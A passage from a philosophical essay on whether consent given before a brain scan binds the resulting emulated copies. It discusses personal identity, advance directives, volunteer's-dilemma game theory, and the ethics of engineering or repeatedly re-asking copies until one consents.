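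Mara might do as the Russian did and tell the operator to ignore any copy that begs him to stop. Beck's objection to the Russian's plan applies to hers too. If the older husband is a different self, who cannot release the wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to give away what would belong to that older self, because on Parfit's view nobody can bind another self by a promise. Similarly, if the copy who begs the operator to stop is the same self as the Mara who gave the instruction, she can withdraw it, and if she is a different self, Mara had no power to bind her. Beck allows that the answer is less clear when a later self keeps some of the old connections and loses others. The wife would then keep part of her obligation and the husband part of his power to cancel it, and it is unclear whether these balance. But a copy who refuses within an hour of waking has kept nearly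 all her connections to Mara, so her power to withdraw the instruction should be nearly complete.

On closest-continuer theories, the form may bind none of the copies. If the biological Mara goes home after the scan, she is the only Mara, and ten new people wake up remembering an agreement that none of them made. The copies are also new people if her body is gone and all ten tie for closest. But if her body is gone and the operator starts only one copy, that copy may be Mara and may be bound by her consent. The operator could then cancel that consent just by starting a second copy, which is hard to believe even for someone who accepts the theory.

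If the copies are new people, somebody else would have to consent for them. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Martine Rothblatt argues that a medical review committee can consent to the creation of a mind that doesn't exist yet. The committee must have that mind's best interests at heart and must not be mainly concerned with an experiment's success. A committee could approve starting a copy of Mara on those terms, but it is hard to see how it could approve a test that leaves her 42 units worse off than she would be without it.

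The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a similar problem in medicine, in which dementia changes a patient so much that a new individual takes her place. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that if the new individual is still a person, the earlier patient may not take over her affairs. They grant the earlier patient something like a property right over her successor only if the successor is no longer a person. Each copy of Mara is as much a person as Mara is, so this right gives Mara no say over any of them.

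### The copy who wakes and refuses

In Egan's novel, Durham gives prior consent under nearly ideal conditions. Nobody has forced or deceived him, and he has made four copies of himself before, so he knows what to expect. All four shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. He believes he is more determined this time and has himself scanned again. The fifth copy wakes with all of Durham's memories and plans, and almost immediately wants to shut itself down. In the novel, 15% of copies made from old or dying people end their lives soon after waking, and so far every copy of a young and healthy person has done so. These figures are invented, but it is easy to believe that Durham could think he was ready to be the copy when he had mostly prepared himself to own one.

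The copy finds that the emergency exit no longer works. Durham has left a note explaining that he had it disabled after the scan. The copy remembers counting on that exit when he agreed to the experiment, and is sure he would never have gone ahead without it. He is therefore trapped in an experiment that he never agreed to, even before the scan. Similarly, nothing that Mara signs after the snapshot can count as consent by copies made from it. They do not remember signing it, and under all three accounts they took no part in it.

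Durham's copy finally offers to help as an equal partner, but not as a piece of equipment. Durham agrees instantly, and he risks little by doing so because the copy still can't leave.

In qntm's short story "Lena", written as an encyclopedia entry, researchers scan the brain of a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo in 2031. For years laboratories duplicate the image only with his permission, or with that of an organisation he founds to manage his rights. By 2049 people are sharing the image and experimenting on it without his permission, and when he tries to stop them, the courts rule that he has no right to control its use. His copies eventually live through more than 152 billion years in total. The copies' only protection is his power to withhold permission, so they have none once he loses it. Any prior consent Mara gives should name the test and limit the number of copies and runs.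 Each copy also needs a right to refuse that doesn't depend on what happens to Mara.

Research ethics already gives human subjects the right to withdraw. The ninth point of the Nuremberg Code lets subjects end an experiment once continuing seems impossible to them, and the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell participants that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal. Subjects need this right partly because nobody fully knows what an experiment will be like until it has begun. A copy also needs it because Mara couldn't know before the scan which copy she was deciding for. The bearer can't learn that she is the bearer until she is running, so if she isn't allowed to refuse then, she never gets to decide about her own case.

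The Helsinki rules also protect people who are not competent to consent. If such a person can express dissent, researchers should respect it. It would be strange to let a confused patient stop an experiment but deny that power to a copy that can think clearly.

A copy's right to refuse means little if she can't use it safely. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) raises the question of whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working on a project because it no longer sees the project's value. If a copy expects to be deleted for refusing, her agreement is barely voluntary. Before telling a copy that she will bear the cost, the operator should therefore promise to keep running her on the same terms as the other copies if she declines.

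Stopping an experiment is technically easier with a copy than with a patient, because an operator can pause the copy at once. But a copy restarted from the same state will be in the same pain. The person being copied needs to decide beforehand whether the operator should restart the copy with a virtual painkiller or load the state saved before the test, which would erase everything the copy has experienced since.

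### What advance directives show

An advance directive contains a competent person's instructions for a time when she can no longer decide for herself. Doctors sometimes follow it even when the patient now seems to want something else. An experimenter might hope that Mara's form works the same way.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, makes the best-known philosophical case for following earlier wishes. In his view, we respect people's choices because autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping our own life according to our own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know what is good for them, since we let people smoke even when they agree that they would be better off stopping. That explanation would also lend little support to an advance directive, because people are poor judges of situations they have never been in. Someone who dreads being kept alive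 with severe dementia is making a judgement about the character of her whole life, and Dworkin argues that we should respect it after she has lost the capacity to make another like it. He calls this precedent autonomy, and he accepts that it can mean denying life-prolonging care to a patient who pleads for it.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness, who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. The man signs a document asking doctors not to give him blood even if he weakens and begs for it. Later he needs a transfusion and begs for it. Dworkin thinks that respect for the man's autonomy does not require the doctors to ignore him, because his plea is a fresh exercise of the same autonomy he exercised when he signed. But if the man is deranged when he begs, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he no longer has the capacity he would need for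 his new wish to cancel the old one.

Mara's copy is like the clear-headed Witness. Dworkin defends past decisions only if the person didn't change her mind while still in charge of her own life, and the copy changed hers while fully in charge of it. A competent copy who objects is therefore a harder case for his argument than a patient with dementia. To enforce the form against the patient, he has to argue that her present wishes lack authority because she has lost the capacity to run her life. He can't argue this about the copy, who can reason as well as Mara could when she signed and knows which copy she is, which Mara didn't know.

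Dworkin's view of autonomy supports listening to a copy that objects, even if an experimenter believes it has merely panicked and will be glad afterwards that nobody listened. He counts at least some failures to live up to one's convictions, in a moment of great temptation, as exercises of autonomy. He would also give a blood transfusion to a competent Jehovah's Witness who asked for one, even if everyone were sure that the man would be appalled the next day.

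Copies are also a harder case for Dworkin than dementia, because his argument depends on identity. He believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and he concedes that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if this were wrong. A patient with dementia has one body and is the only candidate to be the earlier person, but when ten people have an equal claim to be Mara, it is far less clear that any of them is carrying on the life she was trying to shape.

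The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has been Dworkin's main opponent. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) cites research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. People often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their wellbeing, and patients often adapt to lives they once thought unbearable. She concludes that doctors and families should examine how each option would affect the patient now, and reject those that would be painful or distressing. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

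Mara may instead make the opposite error and, like Durham, underestimate how bad it is to wake up as the bearer. She has never felt this particular pain, so she has little to base a forecast on. Dresser's point is that, either way, the later person has better evidence about her own situation than the earlier one had.

*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends Dworkin against this argument. Margo has dementia and enjoys her life, but in Dworkin's version of the case she had earlier asked doctors not to treat her. The paper replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing how they will turn out, so it would be paternalistic to ignore Margo's directive merely because she couldn't foresee how content she would be. This seems a fair reply on behalf of people who sign directives. It would support Mara's right to volunteer for something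 unfamiliar, but it wouldn't help an experimenter justify holding her to it, because we also let people reverse decisions that turn out badly.

Other participants in the debate require much less mental capacity than Dworkin does for a patient's present wishes to be respected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Agnieszka Jaworska thinks a patient's current interests remain authoritative while she can still value things, even if she is too confused to act on her values. Seana Shiffrin's response to Dworkin suggests that even the ability to make choices and exercise a will deserves protection. They disagree about how much capacity a patient can lose before her earlier wishes override her present ones. A newly started copy has lost none, so all sides should accept her refusal.

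The debate would matter for copies if the test affected the bearer's mind. Suppose she agrees after waking, the test then makes her delirious, and she screams for it to stop. She was competent when she agreed, so Dworkin's argument would support continuing if she had foreseen the delirium and asked the experimenter to carry on. Dresser would look at how much she is suffering now, and under the Helsinki rules her dissent should count even though she can no longer consent. Stopping seems safer, because she can begin the test again if she recovers and wants to finish it, but nobody can undo an hour of agony inflicted by mistake.

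### Whether a right to refuse spoils the bargain

A defender of binding consent can argue that the right to refuse hurts the copies it is meant to help. Suppose ten purely self-interested copies agree to the test and a draw picks the fourth. If she goes ahead, she finishes at −42. If she refuses and the operator cancels, she finishes at zero, so she refuses. Any of the others would have done the same, and Mara could have predicted it before the scan. The test never takes place, and the ten copies, who each stood to gain 3 on average before the draw, get nothing. Judged by those prospects, all of them would have been better off if none had been allowed to back out.

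This is a serious argument, and people do bind themselves in advance for such reasons. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. But the ropes save Ulysses himself, whereas holding Mara's bearer to the agreement mainly benefits the other nine copies and leaves her worse off than if she had got out of it. Whether her fair chance of being one of the nine could justify holding her to it is a question about compulsory lotteries, which her signature doesn't settle.

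Ordinary law also distinguishes between making someone pay for breaking a promise and forcing them to keep it. A singer who walks out on a contract may have to pay damages, but English and American courts won't order her to sing. A person who promised to donate a kidney and changed her mind on the operating table would expect the surgeon to stop. We accept that some useful agreements will fail as a result.

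The argument also exaggerates how many experiments would fail. If the chosen copy has a 20% chance of refusing and the operator cancels whenever she does, each copy's average prospect falls from +3 to +2.4 units. Refusal is certain only if the copies care about nothing except their own results, and it would be unusual for a woman like that to sign up for the experiment. A refusal would mean a much greater loss if the research might save many lives, but we don't conscript human subjects for such research either.

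In DataPacRat's story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, an emulation called LoadBear sets terms in advance for running him, but his copies can still refuse some changes. Anybody who follows the terms may download him and run as many copies as they like. He works to pay for his computing time, and he keeps his word because a good reputation makes it more likely that someone will always want to run him. In return, his user may not torture him and must let him contact at least one outside body, such as the Government of Canada. The user may edit his mind only if he permits it or a recognised third party verifies that the edit is necessary. Restoring him to an earlier state requires the agreement of the copy who is running, because it is much the same as deleting him. The terms require that copy to be mentally competent when he agrees, so a user can't make him drunk to get his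 consent.

The story calls this "prior consent" because the copy gives it before the rollback, but it is current consent, since the person consenting is the one who stands to lose. The bargain is weaker where it relies on somebody else's agreement. The copies already running offered a snapshot that dates from LoadBear's death, so each new copy wakes up with no memory of agreeing to anything and learns that the terms, including his debt for computing time, are already in force. He can complain to Canada, but the older copies have, in effect, already signed a "not I" form about his labour.

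### Choosing by a fixed rule

An experimenter who can't rely on Mara's signed consent might instead designate a copy by a rule that needs no agreement, such as sparing the original or using the newest copy.

Sparing the original feels natural, and a biological original couldn't take a test designed for software anyway. She may also have a husband, a job, and children who depend on her. But what she and other people could lose would be an equally good reason to spare a copy with a husband and a job. These reasons also don't help in choosing among ten copies who started together.

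A rule that picks the newest copy is easy to apply. Employers who lay off their most recent recruits can cite the others' longer service, but copies started a second apart have no meaningful difference in service. If the copies have been running for years, the newest loses least by dying, so the rule might be defensible for a painless but lethal test. It has no such justification for Mara's painful test, because pain is no easier to bear for a copy who started yesterday.

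A rule that puts the burden on the newest copy is easy to exploit. Whoever decides when to start the next copy decides which copy will be the newest, and starting it exempts every copy already running. All the existing copies can support such a rule because it will be used on a copy that doesn't exist yet.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that two minds that work in the same way and have the same conscious experiences matter equally, whether they were born, built or copied. They call this principle ontogeny non-discrimination. Anyone who accepts it cannot defend the rule, as some people would, by saying that a copy, or a recent copy, matters less. Mara was born and her fourth copy came from a file, but under this principle that difference doesn't affect whether somebody can wrong them.

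Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment, because two beings may have different interests at stake. They give the example of offering a life-saving treatment to a younger person, who will benefit from it more. This reasoning fits the lethal test. They also accept that the law could have overriding practical reasons to discriminate. If somebody illegally produced huge numbers of copies, the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive to do it again. An experimenter can't use that reasoning to burden the newest copy, because a rule that new copies take the painful tests would give people more reason to make them.

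Some theories of moral status give weight to origins or relationships. Bostrom and Shulman mention Mary Anne Warren's view that pets and babies gain moral status from their relationships with people. But Warren also holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status on their own, and Mara's copies have all of Mara's capacities. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that created the human could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. Neither theory gives a reason to rank a healthy adult mind lower for being a copy.

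A copy's origin may strengthen her claims. Bostrom and Shulman think that whoever causes a digital mind to exist is obliged to consider its welfare. They also observe that a parent has reason not to harm her child both because of the child's moral status and because of their relationship. An operator who starts a copy is arguably in a similar position and owes her more than he would owe a copy that someone else started.

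### A copy made for the test

Suppose the ten copies are already running and somebody proposes starting an eleventh to bear the cost. Each of the ten would gain 8 units for certain, instead of facing a gamble worth 3 on average, so all ten vote in favour. The eleventh ends up at −42. If the operator makes her by copying the third, she will remember voting for the proposal and believing that somebody else would bear the cost.

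The ten can defend their decision to run the test by pointing out that the eleventh copy would not have existed otherwise. Suppose she has a good life, worth 458 units to her, though the same life without the test would have been worth 500. She can hardly complain that she would have been better off never existing.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a community that uses up its resources and greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after three centuries nobody is alive who would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. The people who live with the consequences have lives worth living, and the policy hasn't made them worse off, since without it they wouldn't have been born. Parfit still believes the objection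 to the policy is as strong as it would be if the same people had existed either way. He concludes that a choice can have bad effects even if it is worse for nobody.

Parfit proposes that if the same number of people would exist in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. An operator who can start an eleventh copy and hurt her can also start one and leave her alone, which is better under Parfit's principle. But the other ten might answer truthfully that they would never have paid for an eleventh copy except to test her. The choice is then between ten people and eleven, which the principle doesn't cover. Parfit thought such cases needed a wider theory, which he called Theory X, but he never found one.

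The defence has a simpler weakness that doesn't depend on Theory X. In Parfit's cases, the act that leads to the harm also brings the victim into existence. Ann, for example, can have a child only by taking a treatment that may give her an undetectable infectious disease. If she gets it, she will unknowingly pass it on to her son, and it will kill him when he is about forty. She can't have this son without exposing him to that danger. An operator, however, can start the eleventh copy on Monday and decide on Tuesday, when she already exists, whether to hurt her. Her life is worth 500 units if he cancels and 458 if he goes ahead, so going ahead makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Having started her on Monday doesn't excuse this. A father who has a child in order to sell him into slavery can't defend the sale by saying that he would not otherwise have had the child.

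An operator could try to close this gap by starting the copy in the middle of the test, so that she is in pain from her first moment. But he could still stop at any point after that, so every further second of pain would be a new decision to hurt somebody who exists. If he plans to delete her as soon as the test is over, her life will be almost entirely pain, with nothing good to outweigh it. The claim that she is better off for having existed would then fail even by its own standard.

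A copy who survives might later say she is glad to be alive. That would be some comfort, but Bostrom and Shulman warn against relying on such approval. They think people should try not to make minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would endorse having been made, partly because the maker could have designed them to approve.

Whether the defence applies depends on who the copy is. Thornley makes the general point that, on person-affecting views in ethics, the moral importance of someone's welfare can depend on whether she exists now or would exist whatever we choose. Whether she would exist anyway can depend on the correct account of personal identity. If the copy is Mara, she was alive long before the operator started the machine, so she does not owe her existence to the test.

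An experimenter who relies on both Mara's signature and the non-identity defence may be contradicting himself. The signature counts as the copy's consent only if she is Mara, while the defence requires her to be somebody new who would not exist without the test. Lewis's account might allow him to say both, because it holds that the bearer was one of the persons in the scanner and that there would have been one fewer of them if the operator had never started her. Even then, she is a competent person who can withdraw her consent, and the operator can still ask her on Tuesday morning whether she agrees.

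## Asking the copies for a volunteer

Instead of relying on Mara's signature, the operator could ask the copies for a volunteer once they are running. The copy who agrees then knows that she is the one who will be in pain. She can ask how old her backup is and who will look after her afterwards, and she can say no. Her agreement also weakens the objection she could otherwise make in Scanlon's one-by-one comparison, because she chose the loss knowing how large it was. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. A painful test is a much heavier burden than most work.

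A call for volunteers often decides who takes part among ordinary people, because some are braver or more generous than others. Fresh copies of Mara don't differ in these ways, so the operator may get ten volunteers or none.

### Why the copies answer alike

Suppose the operator asks all ten copies to volunteer at the same moment, in the same words, in identical virtual rooms. Each copy is the same program in the same state with the same input, so each gives the same answer. Random noise in the software might make the answers differ, but every copy would still be equally likely to say yes. Discussion doesn't help while the copies remain identical, because all ten would say the same things at the same time.

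The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, made a related claim about people. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational people in the same dilemma would also reach the same conclusion and would know this about one another, so each should pick the answer that would be best if everybody gave it. He tested this on twenty friends, offering each of them $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. Whatever the others did, a player would earn more by defecting. Hofstadter hoped that everyone would cooperate, but fourteen defected. Unlike his friends, Mara's copies would all reason in the same way, and they wouldn't need to be rational to reach the same answer, because they would also share her mistakes.

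The copies' answer depends on how much they care about one another. If each cares only about herself, all ten refuse, because the volunteer would lose 50 units and gain 8. A selfish copy chosen for the test would back out of an earlier agreement for the same reason.

Hofstadter's argument might persuade a selfish copy to say yes at first. She knows that the others will answer as she does and that the operator needs only one of them, so saying yes gives her the one-in-ten gamble, worth +3, and saying no gives her nothing. But she has agreed only to a risk, and she will withdraw once the operator tells her that she has been chosen.

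A less selfish copy might go through with it. Suppose she gives each other copy's benefit a weight *w*, from 0 if she doesn't care about it to 1 if she values it as much as her own. If nobody else will volunteer, she should go only if 8 + 72*w* is greater than 50, so *w* must be more than about 0.58. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would easily meet this threshold, but a woman who has just discovered that there are nine other copies of her might not.

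The threshold falls as the number of running copies rises. With seven copies, *w* must exceed 0.875, but with a hundred it need only exceed about 0.05. An operator who gets ten refusals could therefore start another ninety copies and ask again, and a mildly generous copy might now feel obliged to agree, even though she would suffer just as much pain.

Even a copy who would volunteer if necessary usually hopes that a sibling will do it. If a sibling goes, the outcome is worth 8 + 22*w* to her, counting her own gain, the gains of eight others and the sibling's loss. If she goes herself, it is worth −42 + 72*w*. She prefers to go herself only if *w* is more than 1, which means caring more about each of the others than about herself. If *w* is between 0.58 and 1, she would rather suffer than lose the test, but would prefer that a sibling go instead.

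### Letting each copy decide by chance

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a puzzle about a group in which exactly one member has to act. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one replies. The thinkers can't contact one another or agree to share the money. If they all reason alike, they will all reply or all stay silent, and either way nobody wins the prize. Hofstadter's solution is for each of them to roll a die and reply only if a certain number comes up.

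Mara's copies could do the same if each has her own source of randomness, since ten copies of one random-number program might all produce the same number. If each of *n* copies volunteers with probability *p*, the chance that a particular copy volunteers and the others don't is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* copies could be the volunteer, so the chance of exactly one volunteer is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Raising *p* increases this chance while *np* is below 1 and reduces it afterwards, so the best choice is *p* = 1/*n*. There is then one volunteer on average, but often there are none or several. The chance of exactly one is 50% with two copies and 39% with ten, and it falls towards 1/*e*, just under 37%, as the number of copies grows.

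If each of ten copies has a one-in-ten chance of volunteering, there is a 35% chance that nobody volunteers and a 26% chance that more than one does. In either case Mara's copies can roll again, which the Platonia players can't. The chance of five rounds in a row without exactly one volunteer is about 9%. Copies that keep rolling until exactly one of them has to go are holding a lottery in which all ten have the same chance.

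Some of Hofstadter's readers objected that a player whose roll requires him to stay silent has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replied that anyone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it. For players with weaker wills, he suggested a button that rolls the die and acts on the result irrevocably. Mara's copies would have the opposite temptation, to stay silent when the roll requires them to step forward. The button would remove that temptation, but it would bind the selected copy to her earlier agreement without asking for her consent at the time. If the copies want to rely on consent, they can use the die to decide whose turn it is and then ask that copy whether she agrees.

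The problem changes when the pain is small enough for a selfish copy to accept it. Suppose a milder test causes 4 units of pain to the copy who takes it and still brings 8 units of benefit to every copy. A lone volunteer gains 4 units overall, so any copy would volunteer if she were sure that nobody else would. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations where one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody and each person is tempted to leave it to the others. He linked them to what Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, which can lead a whole group to do nothing. In his game, players choose at the same time and no volunteer is spared, so if three copies volunteer, all three take the test.

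*Let George Do It* notes that this game has only one equilibrium in which all the players behave alike. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. For the ten copies, this means that volunteering and staying silent must be worth the same on average. A volunteer gets 4. A silent copy gets 8 if at least one of the other nine volunteers, so it gets 8[1 − (1 − *p*)⁹] on average, where *p* is each copy's chance of volunteering. The two are equal when (1 − *p*)⁹ is one half, so *p* is about 7.4%. The chance that nobody volunteers is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰, or 46%, and in that case the copies miss out on 80 units of benefit that one of them could have secured at a cost of 4.

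The copies would do much better if each volunteered with the probability *p* that maximises their average result, 8[1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰] − 4*p*. This is greatest when (1 − *p*)⁹ = 1/20. Each copy then volunteers 28% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is only about 4%.

| How the copies choose | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Average result per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
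| Equilibrium | 7.4% | 46% | +4.0 |
| Best shared probability, all volunteers tested | 28% | 4% | +6.6 |
| All volunteer, operator tests one | 100% | 0% | +7.6 |

The equilibrium is so much worse because each copy in it compares the 4 units she would lose by volunteering with her own gain of 8 and ignores the 72 units that the others would gain. She also treats their choices as fixed. If the other nine each volunteered 28% of the time, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would volunteer. Staying silent would then be worth 7.6 to her and volunteering only 4, so she would stay silent. But if the copies are identical, all ten would reason this way and nobody would volunteer. A copy who understands this has good reason to keep to the shared rule. That reason weakens as the copies diverge and each one's choice becomes a less reliable guide to the others', and the 46% figure then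 becomes a better forecast for selfish copies.

The operator can avoid much of the problem by promising to test only one volunteer, picked at random if there are several. He ought to promise this anyway, because any extra volunteers he tested would suffer for nothing. With the promise in place, extra offers don't harm the group, so the best shared rule is for every copy to volunteer. Copies who treat one another's choices as fixed would still sometimes decline, but the chance that nobody volunteers in their equilibrium would fall from 46% to about 25%.

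Asking the copies one at a time would also break the deadlock, but it gives the operator a hidden way to choose the bearer. Suppose he offers the milder test to each copy in turn and tells her how many have refused. The tenth copy will agree, because +4 is better than nothing. The ninth can predict this and refuse, and so can everyone before her, so the copy he asks last takes the test. If he doesn't tell them their places in the order, identical copies will all give the same answer, and if that answer is yes, the copy he asks first takes the test. In both cases, he chooses the bearer by choosing the order, even though she has formally volunteered.

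### Pressure to agree

After a few weeks the copies will have had different experiences, and one of them may well volunteer without a random draw. If one does, it is worth asking how free she was to refuse.

If one copy volunteers, each of her siblings gains 8 units, so they have a reason to pressure her. They also know her better than any human family could, including which memories make her feel guilty and which arguments she finds hard to resist, because the same arguments work on them. Somebody outside the group should therefore ask each copy privately and never tell the others who refused. If the copies are still nearly identical, asking privately will bring back the problem of identical answers, but it is better for all ten to refuse honestly than for one to agree because the other nine pressured her.

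A copy also depends on whoever runs the hardware. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if, in order to flourish, she needs something that only he can give her and that he is free to withhold. An emulation needs computing time just to exist. Chomanski cites Sandberg's point that anyone with access to the system can erase or change her, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's remark that the manager of a simulated world has "godlike powers" over the minds in it. Unlike airline passengers, who choose to board a plane and trust others with their lives, the emulation was not asked before she was made dependent, and she may remain so for as long as she runs.

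Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what she needs, or if whoever supplies it has less freedom to withhold it. He concludes that competing institutions would probably protect emulations better than a single central one. A copy whose only host is the laboratory that wants to test her is in a weak position to refuse, even if the laboratory has promised to keep running her. She would be freer to refuse if another organisation held a current backup and had agreed in advance to run it.

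Once the copies have diverged, relying on volunteers may also be unfair because the most compliant copy may serve every time. If the group runs five tests and the same copy gives in each time, she finishes at −210 while each of the others finishes at +40. She may have sincerely agreed each time. Bostrom and Shulman worry that demand for such a compliant mind could lead it to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. An operator who saved a snapshot of Mara's most compliant copy could soon fill a laboratory with copies who find it hard to refuse. A group that relies on volunteers should limit how many times anyone can serve, and nobody should choose a snapshot because copies made from it tend to agree.

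### Whether the most committed should go first

Recruiters for medical research have the opposite worry, that people may volunteer because they are poor or easily led, not because they care about the research. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody has a duty to volunteer for medical experiments except in a widespread emergency, and that recruiters should turn first to the people who most identify with the project and its goals. Recruiters would therefore ask the researchers themselves first, and people with little knowledge of the research or little freedom to refuse last. A subject who shares an experiment's aims is in some sense pursuing her own purposes by taking part, so the researchers are not merely using her.

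Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defends Jonas's view that there is no general duty to volunteer but rejects his order of recruitment. Fethe argues that the order adds little to the ordinary requirement of free and informed consent and may even make the consent less valid. This is plausible, since someone devoted to a project may play down its risks or feel that refusing would betray it.

Jonas's order doesn't distinguish between ten fresh copies of the same person. If Mara is a neurologist who has spent her life on the disease under study, all ten copies care about it as much as she does, understand it equally well, and are equally dependent on the operator. His principle is more useful earlier, when somebody decides whose brain to scan. It favours scanning the laboratory's director over a student who needs the money, though the director's copies would still have to decide among themselves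 which one takes part.

Once the copies have diverged, an experimenter may be able to rank them by commitment, but he will find it hard to tell commitment from compliance. A copy who has spent a year helping in the laboratory may have come to believe in its work, or she may have learned to please the people who keep her running. The experimenter also has a motive to create that commitment himself.

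### Copies made to agree

An operator with access to a copy's file could weaken her fear of pain, strengthen her loyalty to the project, and then ask for her consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent, if engineered, does not reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. They don't think giving an AI particular motivations is wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a commercial motive for engineering agreement. Developers who would rather not deal with the moral status of their systems could train them to prefer servitude or to deny that they can feel.

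*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) contains the fullest treatment of engineered consent in an emulation. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that wants a safe and useful emulation and builds one, called Emma, by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, its engineers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They sometimes let her believe that she has escaped, to see what she would do. After millions of subjective years, she would probably say that she enjoys filing tax returns, and her values feel like her own.

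Bradley and Saad find several obstacles to justifying all this by getting Emma's consent. Her consent comes at the end of the process that produces it, so it can't have authorised the process. It should be informed, but the company has to deceive her thoroughly for its tests to work. The treatment would normally be a severe harm and mainly benefits other people, so the company needs stronger evidence that she really consents, just as doctors need stronger evidence from someone donating a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Because the process keeps altering her mind, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she still agrees at the next.

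The first obstacle does not always apply to Mara's copies. Emma starts as an incoherent mixture with no settled values to consult, but a copy of Mara wakes up with the values Mara formed over her life, so the operator can ask her before he changes anything. A copy who has already decided to take the test might want him to calm her nerves first, as a patient might take a sedative before an operation, and her consent would still be her own. But if she refuses and he edits her until she agrees, he has overruled her.

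Some philosophers think it can be acceptable to create a mind that wants to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss Stephen Petersen's defence of making artificial people who desire above all to serve us, and Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious instrument built to take joy in flying into the sun. They doubt that either case is acceptable. Even if both were, Emma's case would be different, because she wants what the company wants only after long training. An operator cannot start a copy of Mara who has always wanted to be the bearer either, and can only take a woman with other plans and change them.

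Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy even if they are happy, free to leave, and have wanted to serve from their first moment. He relies partly on a case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less hard but is doing well in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and makes her psychologically much like Ann. They now want the same things, yet Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, apparently because of how Beth came to want them. Bales accepts that philosophers still dispute whether a person's autonomy depends on her history in this way.

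Copies make the dispute sharper than Mele's example of two students does. Suppose Mara's third copy decides to volunteer after a month of thought, and the operator edits the seventh until her file matches the third's exactly. Both now agree for the same reasons and remember the same month of thought, though the seventh never had that month. The two agreements are equally good if consent depends only on a person's present state of mind, but if history matters, only the third copy has properly consented. Counting the seventh copy's agreement would let an operator get permission for anything by editing a copy, so a reviewer has good reason to treat history as relevant even if the philosophical question remains open. The reviewer would need records of how each copy came to be as she is, because examining the two minds could not show which one had actually spent the month deciding.

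### Asking until a copy says yes

An operator can also engineer consent without editing any copy. He starts a copy from the snapshot, describes the test and asks whether she will take it. If she refuses, he deletes her, loads the snapshot again and asks slightly differently, perhaps changing the wording, the voice or the time of day. An exact repetition would get the same answer, but small changes could sometimes produce a different one.

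If each varied restart has a 1% chance of producing a yes, the operator has about a 50% chance of getting at least one yes within 69 attempts and about a 95% chance within 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). On fast hardware, 300 attempts might take only a morning. These odds assume that he learns nothing from earlier attempts. He can improve them by noting which phrases made a copy hesitate, while every new copy hears his argument for the first time.

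The copy who finally agrees may have been told nothing false and felt no threat, and she would seem a model volunteer to a reviewer who interviewed her. The operator can argue that each copy is a separate person, and that nobody objects when a hospital writes to 300 patients to find one willing subject. It would be odd to tell the patient who agreed that her consent was invalid because 299 strangers had refused.

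But the refusals of 299 strangers reveal little about what the willing patient wants, because she has her own history and reasons. The copies who refused had the same memories, values and fears as the copy who agreed. She differed only in some small change the operator made to get a different answer, such as using a warmer voice. The other copies can't outvote her, since she alone would bear the pain, but their refusals are strong evidence that her agreement is a passing response to the way he asked and that she would withdraw it on reflection. The operator also responded to each refusal only by trying again, so Mara's mind had no way to refuse that he would accept.

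To help check whether her yes is stable, someone else could ask her again the next day, in different words, after telling her how many earlier copies refused and how the operator had varied his approach. If she still wants to go ahead, her consent is much more convincing, because a fluke is unlikely to happen twice. But an operator could get round this check too, by asking both questions on each restart and showing the reviewer only a copy who said yes both times. If each yes were an independent fluke with a 1% chance, he would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting such a copy. That would be a great deal of work by hand, but perhaps not if he automated it.

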